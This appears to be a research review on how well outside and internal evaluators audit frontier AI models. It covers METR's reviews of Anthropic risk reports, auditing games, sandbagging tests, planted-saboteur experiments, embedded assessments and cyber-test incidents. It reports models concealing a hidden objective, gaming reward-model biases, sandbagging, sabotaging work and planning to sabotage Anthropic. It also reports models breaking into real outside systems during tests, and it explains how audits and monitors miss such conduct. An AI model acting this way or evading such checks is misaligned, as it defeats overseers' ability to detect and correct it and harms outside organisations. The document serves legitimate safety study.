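Anthropic also followed up only on answers that implied a higher risk. This could correct a mistaken "likely" but not a mistaken "unlikely", so any corrections would make the risk look lower. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, although it saw only summaries of those conversations. The survey's wording may have had a similar effect. Its title referred to the threshold Anthropic wanted to rule out, and the key table covered abilities that "we don't expect to see".

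METR's remaining significant objections were about the argument rather than the survey. Anthropic had used AI research as an early indicator for other fields without showing that AI would automate those fields later. It had also assumed that the risk would stay low as long as AI could not do all the work. METR pointed out that if AI ran every experiment and people only chose the direction of research, progress could still speed up dramatically.

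### Why METR still agreed

METR judged separately whether the conclusion was true and whether Anthropic had established it. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the original Risk Report. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6. The public had also used the model for months without credible reports that it had largely automated any dangerous field of research.

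Both judgements seem right, but evidence from months of public use can't justify a decision to release a model, because it comes afterwards. Agreement in May therefore doesn't show that Anthropic had good enough reasons in February. It would help even less with a much more capable model, and METR's review did not cover Claude Mythos Preview.

METR's severity ratings can also make the argument look stronger than it was. The earlier 2026 figures in this table are the sum of the issues in METR's final versions and those it removed.

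| METR's review | Earlier version | Final version | Agreed with the conclusion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by Opus 4, October 2025 | 6 significant, 17 minor | 3 significant, 9 minor | Yes |
| Sabotage by Opus 4.6, March 2026 | 8 significant, 15 minor | 6 significant, 9 minor | Yes |
| Automated research, May 2026 | 5 significant, 4 minor | 4 significant, 3 minor | Yes, but because of outside evidence |

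None of the reviews lists a critical issue. But an issue counts as critical only if it makes METR doubt the conclusion, and METR wrote in May that it might have rated some issues critical if it had lacked outside evidence. A flawed argument for a true conclusion can therefore receive the same rating as a fairly good one.

METR removed its objection about the missing answer from its final version's list of issues because it expected Anthropic to correct the text, along with a smaller misstatement about the survey question. METR (2026) published both versions of its review and advised readers to use the original. This is good practice because the final version's summary reports no issues with how Anthropic presented its evidence and mentions the error only in a footnote and an appendix, which a hurried reader could miss.

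Across these three reviews, METR mostly found weak reasoning and too much confidence rather than hidden dangers, partly because a team reviewing a document will mainly find faults in the document. But there was more to find, since an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into a real outside organisation's system in January 2026. Anthropic didn't know about this when METR wrote its reviews in March and May.

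The break-in happened during a cybersecurity test. The test's builder had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but had connected it to the internet by mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had already found three similar incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed some relevant transcripts. Staff came across them in August while collecting material for METR, and found the fourth incident there. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

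Insiders found the incident while preparing for an outside review. METR had recommended in 2025 that Anthropic put more effort into collecting and documenting incidents, because the credibility of a claim to have found nothing concerning depends on how thorough the search was.

### The August 2026 report and its reviewers

In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes, which is close to what METR argued in March. The report also includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. Claude is probably the least independent of Anthropic's reviewers, because similar models often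 make the same errors.

The August report also disclosed a failure that METR's earlier reviews had little chance of finding. Filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping to build biological weapons did not run on contractors' chats for eleven months, until April 2026. METR's May review covered only the February report's section on automated research, and METR stated that it did not examine the sections on chemical and biological weapons. An outside review of one section offers no assurance about the others, though readers who hear that METR reviewed the Risk Report might easily assume it does.

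In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that section of the August report for METR. They describe their work as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Such a review can test the report's reasoning, but it is unlikely to reveal a mistake like the one about training in 2025, which came to light because METR could ask for more information. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, as it could in March and May, but did not. The reviewers changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's checks.

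METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the threshold requires that AI capabilities are improving, or are about to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. Automated research must also be a plausible cause. METR had said in May that Anthropic's argument left out this kind of acceleration, which can happen without full automation. Anthropic told investors in a filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the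 confidential evidence, thinks the company has already crossed it.

METR was now questioning a factual judgement as well as an argument. The risk can be low even if the threshold has been crossed, because the threshold is meant to give warning before the danger arrives. But under the company's policy, crossing the threshold has consequences that a weak survey question does not. Outside readers can only partly check METR's judgement because Anthropic redacted parts of the accompanying assessment.

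## What outsiders can find with more access

METR was able to challenge Anthropic's judgement in November 2026 partly because it had seen confidential evidence. More access should help outsiders find more failures. Experiments with planted faults, like Song's test of AI reviewers, can check this because researchers can count the faults that were missed as well as those that were found.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Bucknall and Chan, 2024) made an early case that auditors need to do more than query a model. It discussed white-box access and "outside-the-box" access to things like training data, documents and the developer's own test results. Experiments often grant both kinds together, which makes it hard to tell which one helped.

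### A model with a hidden objective

In 2025, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams of people to discover what it was. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) explain in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* that the model exploited systematic biases in reward models, which score a model's answers during training, by aiming for answers they would overrate. It also concealed that it was doing this.

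All three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective. The fourth team could only query the model through an API and failed to find it (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*).

Four teams are too few to show that access determined which team failed. If access had no effect and one team was bound to fail, there was still a one in four chance that it would be the API team. The teams may also have differed in skill, as the usability teams in Molich's studies did.

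Anthropic later replayed the game with AI agents, which can play repeatedly without remembering the answer. According to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent found the objective 13% of the time, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Training-data search and interpretability tools, which help auditors see what a model is representing internally, were key to winning. One agent used interpretability to hypothesize that a model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed it with further testing. The researchers had also used the game to develop the agents, so the agents may succeed less often on an unfamiliar model.

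One technique from the original game doesn't require the model's weights. The auditor gets the model to write the user's next message instead of its own reply, because a model that withholds information as an assistant may reveal it in another role. An ordinary chat window doesn't allow this, so some black-box auditors can do much more than others.

A larger experiment gave less support to the idea that auditors need a model's internals. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty. An AI auditor investigated each model and then made ten guesses. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. Its three best tools, all black-box, used a second AI model to generate many varied prompts and raised the success rate to between 52% and 58%. White-box tools did worse,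 and one of them reduced the success rate to 22.3%.

White-box tools helped most with models trained on documents describing the hidden behaviour. This training method came from Anthropic's game, so the game may have been unusually favourable to auditors with white-box access. The study's AI auditor also had no tool for searching the training data. The training data may therefore have helped the winning human teams more than the weights did, but nobody tested the two separately with people.

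### When more access helps

Goyal and colleagues measured the value of access more systematically. They trained small neural networks as auditors on three tasks, and varied each network's level of access to the target model, query limit and size.

| Auditor's task | What helped most | Effect of seeing more of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a model treats two groups | More queries and a larger auditor | Error fell by 0.01 to 0.03, compared with 0.04 to 0.10 from more queries |
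| Detect whether a developer reported the model's answer to a different input | More access | AUC rose from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average |
| Detect whether a language model is lying | More access | AUC rose by 0.13 with one internal layer, and by 0.01 or less with each further layer |

AUC is the measure used earlier for the sepsis model, and a score of 0.50 is no better than guessing. In the second task, an auditor that saw only the model's final predictions stayed at 0.50 no matter how many queries it made. The target models in the first two tasks were small classifiers, so the exact figures may not apply to a frontier model. But an outsider who tests a model through an interface still has to trust that the answers come from that model.

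In the lie-detection task, extra data did not fully make up for the lack of access to the model's internal layers. Auditors with 3,000 transcripts and no such access reached an AUC of 0.90, while those with 100 transcripts and access to one internal layer reached 0.92.

With the most data and access, auditors averaged 0.99 on the type of lie they had trained on but only 0.67 on other types. For some types, seeing more of the model made the results worse. More access can therefore make auditors much better at finding the failures they have prepared for without helping them find others, so it is a weak remedy when outsiders and internal evaluators overlook the same kinds of failure.

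Human auditors with deep access can also do badly. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team from UK AISI and its partners had to decide which of five models were hiding their abilities, or sandbagging. The auditors had 160 person-hours and could examine the models' internal workings. They classified one model correctly, missed one that was sandbagging, and wrongly accused all three honest ones, which their opponents had given odd habits to confuse them. After another 80 person-hours, in which they could also train the models, they got two right, still below the average of 2.5 expected from random guessing.

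Outside auditors can miss most faults even when they have complete records. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), 25 auditors examined research projects, some of which an expert had deliberately sabotaged. They had the full record of each project and 90 minutes of working time, and could run their own experiments. On average, an auditor fully identified a planted fault 17% of the time and missed it entirely 74% of the time. No auditor even partly identified 16 of the 33 faults.

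With half credit for partial answers, a single auditor scored 21.9% on average. The average rose to 47.0% when Shenoy and colleagues pooled the three to six audits of each project. More people with the same access therefore found much more, although pooling assumes that someone can tell correct diagnoses from wrong ones.

### Planted saboteurs at Anthropic

Developers can use planted faults to test their own audits too. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) checked whether Anthropic's usual audit of a new model would catch one that was trying to harm the company. They trained three saboteurs from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that knew about Anthropic's internal work. These models sometimes deleted data, broke code or gave unhelpful answers when working on Anthropic's tasks. Two models without the sabotage training served as controls.

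An automated auditor ran the tests, producing about 2,100 transcripts. Bowman, who does a similar job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to judge which of the five models were saboteurs. He was right about all five, which would happen about once in 32 attempts by tossing a coin for each model.

The automated auditor flagged only one of the three saboteur models by itself. Its notes on individual conversations almost always recorded the sabotage, but its overall reports on the other two models left it out. Those two models' average scores looked normal because the control models also misbehaved in many smaller ways. The company would have missed the evidence in those notes if nobody had read the worst transcripts.

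Bowman too missed some evidence about one saboteur during the test, but he had enough other evidence to identify the model. When researchers gave it the opening words "The next time I'm deployed," it completed the sentence with a plan to sabotage Anthropic.

The result is reassuring only about saboteurs that make little effort to hide. Treutlein and colleagues did not train the models to evade the audit, and they expect sabotage that looks like honest mistakes to be much harder to detect. A model that recognised the audit might also behave well until it was over. But the test was harder than a real audit in one respect, because the control models misbehaved more than the Claude models that Anthropic releases. If the controls had been normal released models, the automated scores would have been enough to identify all three saboteurs.

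No outside team took the same test. Anthropic could have given the five models to one outside evaluator with ordinary API access, another with full access, and a second employee. Since the correct answers were known in advance, this would have come close to the comparison of internal and outside evaluators that this subject mostly lacks.

Insiders might have had an advantage because they knew what Anthropic's daily work looks like. The saboteurs had learned from real internal tasks and mostly behaved normally elsewhere, but they also sabotaged some unrelated programming, which an outsider might have noticed. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave an automated auditor real instructions, tools and code from deployed systems. In audits that looked for cheating on tasks, these materials raised its realism score from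 4.6% to 32.8% but did not significantly change the rate of cheating it found.

### What evaluators see on site

Outside evaluators have usually had much less access than the winners of Anthropic's auditing game. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even with longer tests and full white-box access, an evaluator does not necessarily learn how the company uses and supervises the model.

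Embedded assessments, in which evaluators work on site with employee-like access, are meant to fill that gap. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) explains that these evaluators can test the live systems that monitor and restrict AI agents, rather than a copy that may be out of date. They can also ask staff to demonstrate how a process works and compare what they see with logs and incident reports.

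Evaluators on site could also examine versions of a model from partway through training. Charnock and colleagues cite a study of OpenAI's o3 in which the rate at which the model voiced suspicion that it was being tested rose from 2% to over 20% during one stage of training. A bad tendency can also appear during training and then become invisible, so tests of the finished model might miss it.

Access to staff may matter just as much. For example, an embedded evaluator who could read OpenAI's internal chat about GPT-4o's sycophancy might have asked managers what they planned to do about it. But employees may censor themselves when outsiders are present, or move sensitive discussions elsewhere.

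Anthropic and OpenAI each hosted a small pilot before announcing the broader arrangements of autumn 2026. The OpenAI pilot came after the company's internal models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

| | Anthropic, March 2026 | OpenAI, July and August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | One METR employee | Three researchers, from METR and the safety group Redwood Research |
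| Time on site | Three weeks | Six days, instead of the two first planned |
| Task | Attack part of the system that monitors internal AI agents | Investigate how the agents behaved in the Hugging Face incident |
| Main limits | Covered a narrow range of internal activity | Seven agreed questions, and no queries to the main model involved |

Visiting evaluators in the pilots found previously unknown weaknesses in internal monitoring. This is good evidence that such visits are useful, but weaker evidence that the visitors had to be outsiders. An employee with three free weeks and instructions to attack the monitoring might have found the same weaknesses. Staff already have most of the access that makes an embedded evaluator effective, but they may lack the time, the instructions or the freedom to report bad news.

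The work can be expensive. At OpenAI, the evaluators had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to examine. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable and used about $400,000 of computing credits. Companies also have to provide staff time and secure equipment, and they risk leaking trade secrets. They may worry about lawsuits, since an American court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. The main drawback for evaluators is that people working inside one company can't test another company's models.

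Findings also go out of date as developers change their systems. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend a continuous presence, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. They think the benefits substantially outweigh the drawbacks, based on two small pilots and practice in other industries. That is a reasonable argument for trying the idea, but the benefits have not yet been measured.

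### The risk of thinking like an insider

Evaluators with a continuous presence at a company have time to learn how it works, but they may also come to see its problems as the staff do. The interviews with hackers and software testers suggested that people can benefit from not being told how a feature should work. An evaluator who has spent a year in the same meetings as the developers has lost much of that advantage. Friendships with staff and the hope of a job at the company may also make it harder to write a harsh report.

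Industries with resident inspectors have rules against this. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant, and the main regulator of national banks keeps examiners inside the largest ones. Charnock and colleagues cite requirements in nuclear power, banking supervision and auditing that people rotate between assignments or wait before taking certain jobs. Some senior bank examiners, for instance, must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised.

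These rules are evidence that regulators take the danger seriously, but they don't measure how many problems resident inspectors overlook because of familiarity. The rules also address different threats. A waiting period makes a future job less tempting, but it doesn't correct assumptions an inspector has already absorbed. Rotation helps with those assumptions, but it replaces someone who knows the systems with someone who has to learn them.

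The total number of findings could hide a drop in reports of the weaknesses that insiders are least likely to raise. Suppose a company has 80 weaknesses that are hard to find without detailed knowledge of its systems, and 20 that its staff have come to regard as normal. A new evaluator has a 20% chance of reporting each of the first kind and a 50% chance of reporting each of the second, and so reports 26 on average (16 + 10). After a year on site, the chances are 50% and 10%, and the average rises to 42 (40 + 2). A company that looked only at the total would see a large improvement, even though the evaluator now reports an average of 2 of the weaknesses that staff regard as normal, down from 10.

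Charnock et al. suggest that the evaluators' off-site colleagues periodically review the findings. This would be more informative if the reviewers first judged the raw evidence without seeing the embedded team's conclusions. If they repeatedly objected to what the embedded team had accepted, familiarity would be a likely cause.

### When the outside tester fails

Outsiders also make mistakes. In 2026, AI models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The outside evaluator Irregular later confirmed that these incidents, which had at first looked separate, were all part of the same issue in its testing (Constantin, 2026, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*).

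*Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a case in which a set-up error let models reach the internet, as also happened in the break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6. Irregular had given the models a fictional target that happened to share its name with a real website, and a model attacked the real site, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise.

Google's model broke into three companies' systems in May, but Irregular did not tell the developers about the problem until late July. The four companies then disclosed their incidents separately over seven weeks, with Google last. During that time, the public could easily have mistaken one faulty test set-up for four independent signs that developers were losing control of their models. Constantin argues that we can learn more from the incidents about how companies manage a supplier than about what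 the models can do.

That is largely right about Irregular, but a separate incident at UK AISI makes it harder to blame one supplier for the whole problem. The institute deliberately gave models internet access so they could download tools during a simulated attack. It told them which networks to attack, but not exactly what they could do online. It identified 19 events in which models went beyond the test, two involving an OpenAI model and the rest a model from another company. Security monitoring caught the activity three days after the evaluation began, and the institute contained it within about an hour.

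OpenAI attributes both incidents to test conditions combined with increasingly capable models. It promised to review how it agrees on the scope, isolation and monitoring of outside tests. A developer that gives outsiders a model with fewer safeguards evidently needs to check their precautions, just as they check the developer's.

When several companies rely on the same evaluator, one mistake can affect all of them. Suppose each evaluator has a 10% chance of overlooking some class of failure. If four companies hire different evaluators whose mistakes are independent, the chance that all four overlook it is 0.01%, compared with 10% if the companies share one evaluator. Sharing does lower the chance that at least one company is affected, from 34% to 10%, but if the shared evaluator overlooks the failure, another company's audit is unlikely to expose the mistake.

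Adding evaluators helps only if they have different weaknesses. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) presents a simulation of AI auditors that share weaknesses to varying degrees. In its least diverse set-up, the chance that every auditor missed a fault levelled off at 9% after three or four auditors, whereas two fully independent reviewers would have reduced it to 1%. These figures come from assumed values, not measurements, so they illustrate the problem but don't show how large it is among real evaluators. A company worried about a shared blind spot would still do better to hire a second evaluator whose methods and test environments differ from the first's.
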